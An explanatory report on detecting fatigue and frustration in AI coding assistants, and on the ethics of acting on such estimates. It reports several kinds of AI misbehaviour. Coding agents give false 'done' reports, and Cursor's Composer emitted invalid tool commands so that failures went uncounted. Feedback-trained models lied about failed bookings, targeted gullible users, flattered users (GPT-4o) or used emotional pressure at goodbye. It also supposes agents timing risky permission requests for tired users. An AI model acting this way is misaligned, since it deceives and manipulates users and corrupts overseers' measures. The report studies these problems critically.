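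Participants logged their interruptions for a week before the light was in use and again in the second week of use. Among the 36 people with enough data, interruptions fell 46%, from 4.1 to 2.2 a day. The study had no control group, and some participants may have become less careful about logging.

Detecting busy moments probably did not produce the whole effect. In usage logs from 47 participants, the light was red or flashing about 14% of the time, or 23% excluding time away. If interruptions were equally likely at any moment when people were present, preventing every interruption during that time would have reduced them by 23%, half the reported drop. Colleagues may have tended to interrupt at busy moments, which would make the possible reduction larger. But participants also said that the lights made everyone think harder about interrupting. One said that people had started asking first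 even when the light was green or the colleague had no light.

The three versions of the program did not differ significantly in their effect on interruptions, so better detection may not have mattered much. Züger and colleagues still argue that the automatic measure mattered, because people often forget to update a manual signal. They also note that earlier on-screen indicators hadn't reduced in-person interruptions, which suggests that the visible lamp mattered too. A comparison with lamps that changed colour at random would help to separate the effect of the automatic measure from that of the lamp.

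In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that the light captured their availability accurately, but 64% mentioned situations when it was wrong. One participant's light was mostly green during debugging, when interruptions were very disruptive, and sometimes red during undemanding emails. A programmer who spends the evening reading an agent's changes would probably have a green light most of the time. *From Lab to Field* (Maleck and Gross, 2026) describes ongoing work on interruption management based on cognitive load, which could in principle recognise this kind of quiet concentration.

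### Tutors that respond to students' states

Tutoring systems provide the best evidence from controlled trials on responding to a person's state. But in most of these trials, the adaptive tutor also gives students extra help or encouragement, which could be useful at any time. To test whether detection matters, researchers need a control group that receives the same help regardless of the students' state.

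D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, review several trials, including those of Affective AutoTutor and UNC-ITSPOKE in the table below.

| Tutor or study | State detected | Comparison | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective AutoTutor | Boredom, confusion, frustration | Same tutor without emotional responses | Gain for students with little prior knowledge, in the second session |
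| UNC-ITSPOKE | Uncertainty | No extra explanations, or extra explanations at random | No significant gain |
| Later ITSPOKE trial | Disengagement, with or without uncertainty | Tutor that ignored both | No significant gain overall; a gain for men |
| Eye-Mind Reader | Mind-wandering | Same help at the same points, whatever the reader's state | None at once; a gain after a week |

Affective AutoTutor is the closest system to a coding assistant that responds to frustration. It estimated each student's state from the conversation, posture and face, and responded with encouragement, such as telling a confused student that the material can be confusing and that they would get it. Researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to this tutor or the ordinary one for two half-hour sessions. In the first session, students with more prior knowledge did worse with Affective AutoTutor than with the ordinary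 tutor. Students with less prior knowledge benefited from it, but the control group received no encouragement, so the gain may have come from the encouragement itself rather than from its timing.

A trial of the physics tutor UNC-ITSPOKE directly tested whether the timing of explanations matters. The tutor added an explanation when a student gave a correct answer but sounded unsure. One control group got no such explanations, and another got them at random points. Among 72 learners, those with the adaptive tutor learned slightly more than either control group, but the differences weren't significant. Mistakes in detecting uncertainty reduced the number of explanations the adaptive group received, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from a more accurate detector.

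*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) reports the later trial, which had 67 students. When a student seemed disengaged, the tutor offered a short tip, along with a progress chart or an easier exercise. Men who used this version achieved 62% of their possible improvement between the tests, compared with 39% for men who used the ordinary tutor. Women achieved 41% with this version and 55% with the ordinary tutor, but that difference was not significant.

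Each group had only seven to eleven men. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, adapting to uncertainty had helped only women, so chance may explain some of the differences. No group received tips at random times, so even the gain for men can't be attributed to detection.

The clearest evidence for detection comes from *Eye-Mind reader* (Mills, Gregg and colleagues, 2020). The study's program used an eye tracker to estimate when a reader's mind was wandering. It then asked the reader to explain the current idea in their own words and, if the answer was poor, to reread the passage. Each reader had a partner in the control group who received the same requests at the same points, whether or not the partner's mind was wandering.

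The two groups did equally well immediately after reading. A week later, the group with the correctly timed requests did better by about 0.3 standard deviations on both comprehension tests, so a randomly chosen member of that group would outscore a randomly chosen control about 59% of the time. Both groups received the same help, so this modest gain came from matching the help to the reader's state. However, mind-wandering is a lapse of attention rather than fatigue or frustration, and coding tools don't ordinarily have an eye tracker.

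*MathBuddy* (2025), a tutor based on a language model, estimates emotions from students' messages and faces. Students tried it with emotional adaptation on and off, and average satisfaction was generally higher with it on. The comparison doesn't show whether the estimates needed to be correct, because the tutor might have pleased students just as much by being kind to everyone.

Kind wording may also improve the experience without solving the problem. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined replies to confused students that acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement. This wording had no detectable association with the student's understanding or renewed confusion in the next message. The study could not measure longer-term effects such as persistence. Finding the right file would probably help a programmer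 with a failing test more than sympathy would.

### Proposing a break

Existing break reminders mostly avoid estimating fatigue. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes optional settings in Claude, in beta on several plans. Users choose how much time they can spend with Claude in a day before a reminder appears, and which hours to keep for other things. They can continue past either limit. Anthropic describes both settings as reminders of the user's own preferences.

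Vibe Check, an add-on for Claude Code, suggests a short break every 20 minutes and a full one every 50. It uses the gap before a user's next prompt to infer whether they took a break, and resets its timers if the gap is at least 15 minutes. This test is weak when an agent is working, because someone who watches the agent for 15 minutes without typing might be counted as having rested.

Even without such a setting, Claude has told users to sleep. Fortune (2026) reports that some users found the messages thoughtful, while others found them annoying because Claude often got the time wrong. One user said Claude often did this at around 8:30 in the morning, and another received the advice for the third time in one night. A single unwanted message does little harm, but the harm grows with repetition, and the user may start to ignore the advice even when it is right.

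A fatigue detector could improve on a timer for break reminders by not interrupting rested people and by reminding tired ones sooner. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same number of reminders, one group when the detector identifies fatigue and the other at fixed intervals, and compare how rested people felt and how many mistakes they made.

### Asking the user

A tool that is unsure can ask the user. LookOut had two probability thresholds. It waited below the lower one, asked whether the user wanted help between the two, and acted without asking above the higher one. If the user ignored the question, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

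Let *q* be the loss to the user from answering a question, and suppose the tool then acts only if the user wants it to. The expected value of asking is *p* × *b* − *q*. Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* > *q* / *b*, and better than acting immediately if *p* < 1 − *q* / *c*.

With the earlier values of two minutes and one minute, and a question that takes ten seconds, asking is the best choice when *p* is between 8% and 83%. At 25%, asking gains 20 seconds on average, while acting immediately loses 15. So a quick question can be worthwhile even when the alarm is too unreliable to justify changing the plan.

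The detector also helps the assistant decide when to ask. In the 1,000-window example, asking only after the 300 alarms would save 100 minutes overall, whereas asking in every window would save only 33 minutes, even if the user never tired of the question.

These gains depend on the question taking little of the programmer's time. If it breaks their concentration and takes 40 seconds in total, the two thresholds meet at one third, and asking is not better than both alternatives at any probability. A tool can reduce the time lost by waiting for a natural pause, such as the end of the agent's turn.

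The wording of a question also matters. If the tool asks "Are you frustrated?", the answer labels the user's state, but the tool still has to work out what to do. "Shall I undo this and look for another file?" is easier to answer, and the answer shows whether the user wants that action. Even this kind of question can become a nuisance. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor retrained its coding agent on users' reactions, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But because the training objective was badly chosen, the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

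For frustration, asking users directly has an advantage, since most detectors are built only to predict what the user would have answered. Zhang and colleagues found that, for stress, even an earlier answer can be about as informative as sensor data.

Self-reports are less reliable for cognitive load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured how quickly computer science students reacted to a simple physical signal while they tried to understand code. Slower reactions indicate a higher load. Students who had used AI still reacted about 7% more slowly than the control group during a later quiz without it, and the study found that they did not accurately perceive their own effort. A student may therefore sincerely report feeling fine while overloaded.

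Users can also state a preference in advance, which avoids repeated questions. According to daily.dev, Windsurf, another AI code editor, lets users choose how bold its completions are, from cautious suggestions to predictions several lines long. A setting like this won't adjust automatically when a programmer gets tired, but the programmer can change it without the tool having to estimate their state.

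## When adaptation becomes manipulation

If a tool adjusts how bold its completions are based on an estimate of a programmer's mood, the programmer may not know that anything has changed, or why, as they would if they had chosen the setting themselves. EU law bans some manipulative uses of AI, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Hidden influence and open guilt trips

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, so manipulated people don't fully understand why they acted as they did. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers people reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they know what is happening.

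Hidden influence usually exploits a weakness, such as a bias, a lack of information or a passing emotion, and it works better when tailored to one person's weakness. For influence to count as manipulation, Susser and colleagues strictly require only that it be intentionally hidden. Well-meant influence can still be manipulation. In one of their examples, a person who loves martinis agrees that they shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Their friends post articles about alcohol and weight gain, knowing the person will probably see them, and the person stays sober. The friends have manipulated the person, even though the person agrees with the result.

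Estimates of people's emotions could be used to manipulate them. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "overwhelmed". Facebook denied targeting advertisements this way. Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative if it took place.

Uber sent messages to drivers who were trying to log off, for example telling them that they were $10 short of earning $330. The messages exploited drivers' preoccupation with goals, but they were neither hidden nor closely tailored to individuals, so Susser and colleagues don't count them as manipulation. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for moments when a driver was desperate for money. A frustration detector could allow similar timing in a coding tool.

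Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be quite open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on bad reasons, and was not tricked in either case.

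Klenk also thinks manipulation should not depend on whether the target notices it. If it did, a sneaky car seller would stop being a manipulator as soon as the buyer saw through the sales pitch, and governments might conclude that they should educate buyers instead of restraining sellers. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also judging practices. They call a strategy a manipulative practice if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, even if one buyer sees through it.

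On Klenk's account, manipulators choose a method to get a certain effect and don't care whether it shows the other person any reasons for going along. Klenk first called this carelessness but later preferred "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that manipulators can plan very carefully. On this view, manipulation is sometimes acceptable, as when parents steer small children.

Under both accounts, most secret uses of a user's estimated mood by a coding tool would be wrong. The accounts differ on open emotional pressure, such as an agent pleading with a user not to close the session. Neither easily covers a manipulative habit that a model picks up in training without anyone planning it, a risk that *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls "unwitting manipulation". It is therefore more practical to judge a coding assistant by its responses than by anyone's intentions.

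### Four responses to a tired or frustrated user

We can ask three questions about a response:

- Does the user know that the tool has estimated their state and is acting on the estimate?
- Whose goal does the response serve?
- Would the user endorse the response when rested and calm, if they knew how the tool had chosen it?

The question about disclosure comes directly from the hidden-influence account. The question about goals matters because a company can profit from a response that doesn't help the user. The question about endorsement adapts Allen Wood's argument, quoted by Susser and colleagues, that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they were thinking clearly.

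An undisclosed estimate is not manipulation by itself. Claude Code's search for swear words, for example, doesn't seem to change how the assistant responds.

| Response | Does the user know? | Whose goal? | Would they endorse it? | Real or hypothetical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upgrade offer timed to frustration | Not unless the tool explains the timing | Mainly the company's | Probably not | Hypothetical here; the Facebook document described something similar |
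| A failure report softened to avoid anger | No | A better score for the agent | No | False reports are common; anger as their cause is unproven |
| A request for risky permission when the user is tired | They see the request but not why it came now | Getting approval | Probably not, if the step is irreversible | Hypothetical |
| A suggested break | Yes, if they set the reminder | Usually the user's | Often | Break reminders exist; a manipulative version is hypothetical |

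An upgrade offer becomes manipulative when the company times it for moments of annoyance because annoyed people are less careful with money. An offer to an annoyed user isn't always manipulative. If an agent has edited the wrong file three times, a larger model might help. The company could base the offer on the failures and have the tool explain this: "This model has failed three times. A larger one may do better, but it costs more." The company would still have a conflict of interest, because it would earn money from failures it ought to fix.

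Suppose the agent asks at 00:50 for permission to delete some old database tables. The work may simply have reached that step. But the tool would be manipulating the user if it delayed the request until it estimated that the user was tired and therefore more likely to agree. If people do approve more requests late at night, a system trained to maximise approvals could learn to ask then, even if nobody programmed it to. The tool could instead use the same estimate to protect the user, by suggesting that the deletion wait until morning and explaining why.

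The break reminders in Claude are easy to justify because users set the limits themselves. But a company short of computing power might tell its heaviest users that they looked tired in order to reduce demand. Some of them would be tired and might benefit from a rest, but the company would still be hiding its reason, much like the friends who posted the articles about alcohol.

### How a false "done" can score better

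A failure report can become misleading because of how a company measures success. Suppose a company trains its agent to cause as few frustrated messages as possible. The agent has failed to fix a test, and it can either admit this or say "done". With invented numbers, the average report leads to this many frustrated messages:

| | At once | Later | Full count | Count in the telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
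| Honest failure report | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False "done" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The telemetry records all the immediate messages but only a fifth of the later ones, so the false report scores 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. It causes 50% more frustration than the honest report but gets half the score. Training would therefore favour the false report, even if everyone at the company wanted an honest agent.

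There are many ways to miss the later messages. The programmer may find the fault a week afterwards, complain to a colleague, or open a new session that nobody connects with the old one. If the telemetry catches a share *c* of the later messages, the honest report wins only when

0.1 + 0.5 × *c* > 0.4

This means *c* must be above 60%. A more accurate frustration detector wouldn't solve the problem. If it recognised 75% of the frustrated messages in the telemetry, the scores would be 0.3 and 0.15, and the false report's score would still be the better one.

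Even complete telemetry might not be enough. Suppose half the later frustrated messages are never sent because those users never discover the fault. The full count for the false report falls to 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, which is better than the honest report's 0.4. Users with an undiscovered fault in their code may be worse off than those who complained, but they look satisfied in a count of frustrated messages. The company therefore has to check separately whether reports are true.

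Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, built FaithDetector for this purpose. It uses a language model to compare the claims in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. If each report in our example contained one claim, penalizing each alarm a quarter as much as a frustrated message would be just enough to make honest reports score better. But an agent trained with this penalty might also learn to make false claims that FaithDetector misses.

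### False reports in coding sessions

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 of agents' work reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. They also examined 339 such claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted or corrected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong repository. Other errors were minor, such as a wrong count of to-do files.

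*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found inaccurate reports in about 23% of 16,118 episodes in which something went wrong and the developer objected. Problems became less frequent during the study, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

The errors mostly make the agent look better. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but if the mistakes were random, some would probably have made the agent look worse.

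*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that agents that fail at long programming tasks often stop early and report success. For six of the models, the typical failed step left between 77 and 93 minutes unused. The agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and many explained away evidence of a defect. Overconfidence seems a better explanation than an attempt to avoid anger, because a benchmark doesn't normally include an irritated programmer. Earlier training on people's reactions could still have encouraged the agents to stop early and report success.

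Researchers could test the effect of anger by giving an agent the same impossible task after calm messages and after angry ones. If the agent admitted failure less often after the angry messages, that would be direct evidence of softening.

The evidence is clearer on what happens after a false report. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of users' messages in the cases they followed, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 31% when they excluded the message that first challenged the report. This is consistent with the later frustration in our example, but it doesn't measure how much of that frustration the false claim caused, because the work itself had often failed too. The researchers selected cases in which users had noticed a problem, so we can learn little from their data about users who never found out.

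### Training on users' reactions

The best experimental evidence that training on feedback can produce manipulation comes from outside coding. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

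The researchers tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained then stopped lying about bookings but learned a subtler tactic that was harder to detect. It discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another experiment, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to identify those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users would also have revealed little, because harmful responses to 2% of users can raise the overall rate by at most two percentage points. To find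 out whether its coding agent misled tired people, a company would have to examine their sessions separately.

The model targeted those users even when the researchers didn't describe them as gullible. So withholding a fatigue score from a coding agent may not be enough to prevent manipulation if users' messages show that they are tired.

The booking task resembles a coding agent's work because people may judge either agent's report before they can see whether the work succeeded. But programmers can run the code, and they are less predictable than a language model playing a user. Williams and colleagues also used conversations of only one or two turns. Their experiments show what training can produce but don't measure how often it does so in real products.

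Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can retrain its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and produce a new version in about five hours. Cursor at first excluded from retraining any case in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

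As with the false "done" in our example, this happens because the score leaves out some failures. But Composer did not exploit anyone's emotions, and Jackson and colleagues don't report any false claims of success. They argue that real users make cheating harder because people who want to get their work done will object. This is convincing for problems that users notice quickly. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, so it could miss complaints about a fault that takes a week to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect users to judge finished work as agents take on longer tasks. This should help if users check the work as well as the agent's report.

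In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

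Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This incident involved real users of a widely used product, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation that pleasing people in the short term can mislead a company. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Coding agents have some protection against flattery because users can see when praised code doesn't run, but they have less protection on questions of judgement. For example, if an angry programmer says at midnight that they are going to rewrite the whole parser, an agent may get a better rating for agreeing than for suggesting that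 they look for the one faulty line.

### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide the clearest examples of emotional pressure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with six of these apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the companion would suffer. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used these tactics.

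The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 people. After a 15-minute chat, each person said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics kept people talking longer.

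People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app. A company would therefore be wrong to take longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

Many of these appeals were not hidden. When a chatbot claimed to grab one participant's arm, the participant replied, "Are you threatening me?" On Klenk's account, such appeals are still manipulative because they give no good reason to stay. To call these appeals manipulative, Susser and colleagues would have to show that something else was hidden, such as the app's commercial purpose.

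We can't tell from the results how often coding tools do anything similar. Programmers usually want finished code rather than company, and they can close a session without saying goodbye. But a company that charges by use could also gain from longer sessions, and its agent could easily arouse curiosity by saying, "Before you go, I noticed something odd in your login code." If there is a real fault, the agent should describe it at once ("The login code accepts expired passwords") so that the programmer can decide whether the fix can wait until tomorrow.

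### When ignoring distress does harm

An assistant that ignores users' feelings to avoid manipulating them can also cause harm. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small percentage of companion app users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or harmful replies. A coding agent will probably receive such messages less often, but if a programmer writes that they can't go on, the agent shouldn't just keep fixing the test. It doesn't need telemetry to recognise distress that the user has stated.

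Ordinary complaints can also contain useful information. One user in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that a new build was "broken still" after testing it on fresh data. Another said the automated checks were still failing and offered to move the session to a Windows machine, where the agent could look for the fault. An agent that dismissed these messages as bad temper would miss test results it needed.

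Treating everyone the same way isn't neutral either, because a permission request that is clear enough at noon may be too easy for a tired user to approve at 00:50. This is a good argument for adapting to fatigue, at least with responses that do little harm to a rested user, such as showing more clearly what a deletion will remove.

To be considerate, an assistant can change its tone or put the most important information first, but it shouldn't change or hide the facts. Delaying bad news is risky even when the motive is kind. If the assistant waited until morning to report that the test still failed, the programmer might release the broken code overnight. At 00:50, it could write: "The date test still fails, and I haven't found the cause. I've undone my edit and saved some notes in case you want to continue tomorrow."

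## What employers can see and how exposure can be limited

If a coding assistant misjudges how tired a programmer is, it may waste a few minutes of their time, but an employer that makes the same mistake can do more lasting harm, such as passing them over for promotion. The risk depends on who receives the evidence of fatigue and whether it still includes the programmer's name.

### From the keyboard to the manager

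In the session described at the start, the programmer swore at the agent. Suppose their employer has Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations. The table shows where evidence of the swearing would end up.

| Place | What exists there | Who can read it | Does it carry a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's computer | The prompt, the refusals and the result of the keyword search | The programmer and whoever administers the computer | It is the programmer's own computer |
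| Anthropic | The prompt, which the model needs in order to answer, and a yes-or-no value for negative wording | The Claude Code team has a dashboard of the yes-or-no values | A rate needs no names, but the events behind it may carry an identifier |
| The employer's administrators | Exported events and usage statistics | Owners, administrators and anyone with access to the collector | Usually an email address |
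| The manager | A summary of the team's sessions | People who run the report or receive a link | Hidden unless the organisation allows names |

Only Anthropic seems to receive the yes-or-no value. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* does not list it among the statistics for administrators. But if text logging is on, the employer doesn't need the value, because the employer's own export contains the swear word beside the programmer's email address.

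### Smart Reports

Smart Reports summarise a team's use of Claude for administrators and managers. They left beta on 28 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). An owner of the organisation's account must switch them on and can let team leads run reports on their own groups.

According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, a user with access chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days, the products to cover and any questions of their own. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts the sessions by kind of work and adds up what each kind cost. The user can click on a kind of work to list its sessions, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary.

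Part of the report counts the most common frictions, including missing connectors (links to other software), output that didn't match the request, tool failures and rework loops. If the sample included the evening session, Claude might label it as mismatched output or rework. Like the categories in /insights reports, these labels are poor evidence of frustration, and a manager sees only the summary.

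By default, the report shows "User" in place of each name and hides the session's identifier. If an owner allows attribution to individuals, names stay hidden until a reader chooses to reveal them, and the system logs each reveal. The log doesn't stop a manager from looking, but it may discourage idle curiosity, provided somebody checks it.

Some restrictions are always on. Readers can't ask about health, union activity, harassment complaints, political or religious views, personal life, feelings about a named person, or a named person's morale. The report also omits the summary of any session that Claude recognises as involving one of these topics.

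A manager therefore can't ask whether Priya's morale is falling. But the wording doesn't seem to rule out asking which kind of work produces the most irritated messages, because that question isn't about a named person. If Priya is the only person who works on the date parser, the answer may still be about her. Fatigue isn't listed by name, though Claude might treat a message about exhaustion as a health matter.

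Anthropic also warns organisations not to use Smart Reports to evaluate individual performance or make employment decisions, but the software can't enforce this once a manager has read the report.

### Objections to Smart Reports

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts that the anonymity will hold, because people used ordinary language models to de-anonymise an earlier Anthropic dataset. Wilkins also objects that sorting work by cost and output lets managers monitor how efficient their employees seem.

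Doubts about anonymity are reasonable, particularly in small teams. If a report on six programmers lists a costly session from 14 October with the summary "repeated attempts to fix leap-year handling in the date parser", whoever assigned that task can immediately identify the programmer.

An owner who didn't know about the task could instead use Anthropic's spend report, which lists each person's email address and their spending by product and model for any chosen dates in the last 90 days. If only one of the six spent much on Claude Code on 14 October, the session was probably theirs. The owner would not have pressed the button that reveals names, so the log of reveals would have no entry. Enterprise administrators below the rank of owner couldn't do this, because they can't view spending.

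*Les nouveaux rapports intelligents de Claude d'Anthropic*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes managers flagging "off-topic" conversations, but according to Anthropic, the report shows only the total number and cost of personal or off-topic sessions, without names or summaries. Such a total reveals little about a department of 300 people, but in a team of four it can lead colleagues to guess whose sessions were counted.

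An engineer at the website builder Wix says in Anthropic's announcement that each of Wix's reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions and shows common problems and recurring workflows. At that scale, a manager has little reason to care who ran a particular session. But Anthropic's guide recommends running reports on specific teams because the results are easier to act on, and it mentions no minimum team size.

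### Statistics that name people

Anthropic's other statistics show more about individuals than Smart Reports do. Anthropic lists a leaderboard that ranks Claude Code users by pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) or lines of code, an export of the users on it, and a list of the top spenders. None of these measures frustration, but a manager could take a fall in someone's ranking as a sign that the person was tired or struggling, even if that person had spent the month reviewing other people's code.

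GitHub suggests using trends in Copilot's acceptance rate to find out whether developers trust its output. That is a fair starting point for a whole company, but Copilot's statistics also cover individual users, and one person's low rate could reflect distrust, irritation, high standards or an unusual programming language.

GitHub suggests that administrators load the exported data into Copilot Chat and ask which users interact with Copilot but accept little code. The query would find people who may need help because the tool isn't working well for them, but also people who ask questions and then write the code themselves. GitHub acknowledges that people in its "passive user" category may use Copilot regularly without applying its edits.

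The standard Copilot metrics give counts for named users, without their conversations. Smart Reports are based on conversations and hide users' names by default. Conversations are better evidence of a person's mood than counts are, so allowing Smart Reports to show names is a more serious step than adding another count to the standard metrics.

### Meta's keystroke programme

In 2026, Meta collected much more detailed data from its own staff to train AI models. Its Model Capability Initiative captured US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, as Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. Meta told staff that models still lacked some basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into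 AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Meta also said that the data was "not used for any other purpose" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). None of these reports suggests that the company estimated anyone's mood. But if a record of keystrokes includes precise times, a later project could use it to compute the dwell and flight times that stress detectors need, without collecting anything new.

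The programme changed quickly under pressure:

- **April:** Meta announced the programme to staff, at first with no way to opt out.
- **Early June:** After a petition had gathered more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let employees pause collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request.
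- **22 June:** Meta paused the programme to investigate how sensitive data had become readable by anyone at the company. The data reportedly included private conversations and performance data.
- **September:** The programme was still suspended. Meta said that participation would be optional if it returned.

More than 1,800 employees eventually signed the petition. Staff worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. Opponents said the 30-minute pauses did not go far enough. Employees can pause the tool before a planned task such as opening a bank statement, but pauses are less useful for hiding frustration because people rarely know in advance when they will lose their temper.

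According to Business Standard, Meta hasn't explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on it. Even if Meta used the keystrokes only for training, colleagues could still have read things that nobody meant them to see.

### How a signal finds new uses

Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in measuring feelings at work directly, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). A patent is weak evidence of a company's plans, since companies patent many ideas they never turn into products.

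The more likely route may be gradual, with a company finding further uses for a signal it already has. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American, in its article on Claude Code's keyword search, that how a company uses a prediction is "a separate governance question" from how simple the prediction is. Bogen compares AI tools with older internet platforms, where small behavioural cues came to determine what people saw and how the platforms categorised them.

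The count of angry prompts could spread in this way. A company starts by comparing releases. Its support team then asks which customers are angriest, so that it can help them, and its sales team wants the same list before contracts come up for renewal. Finally, a large customer asks for the figures on its own staff. Each request sounds reasonable to the person making it. (This sequence is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has done any of it beyond comparing releases.)

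The detector's accuracy would stay the same, but the consequences of an error would grow. If only one alarm in four is correct, three quarters of the alarms on a list of named employees would flag someone who was not frustrated at the time.

### What monitoring does to workers

Employers might accept these risks if monitoring made people work better. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 independent samples to find out. A correlation of 0 means no relation:

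| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The correlation between monitoring and stress is small (0.11). If half of a large group were monitored, a random monitored worker would be more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 56% of the time. The correlation was stronger (0.27) when the monitoring system gave workers feedback, which is relevant to any dashboard that tells programmers how frustrated they seem.

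It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. The correlation was zero in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplaces. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect, which is plausible because nobody can lose their job over a few minutes of observation in an experiment. But most of the workplace studies compared people who were already monitored with people who weren't, and employers may do more monitoring in stressful jobs such as call-centre work. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, long before coding agents.

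The evidence that monitoring does not improve performance is stronger. A separate 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, with more than 23,000 subjects, also found no correlation between the two, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. The meta-analysis did find that monitoring of any type was associated with more stress.

The same article describes a different outcome at an Australian mining company, where headbands that track brainwaves helped cut fatigue-related accidents almost to zero. A miner who falls asleep at the wheel is in immediate danger, so even a fairly unreliable alarm can be worth having. Such an alarm is harder to justify for programmers, who can usually leave their work until morning when they are tired.

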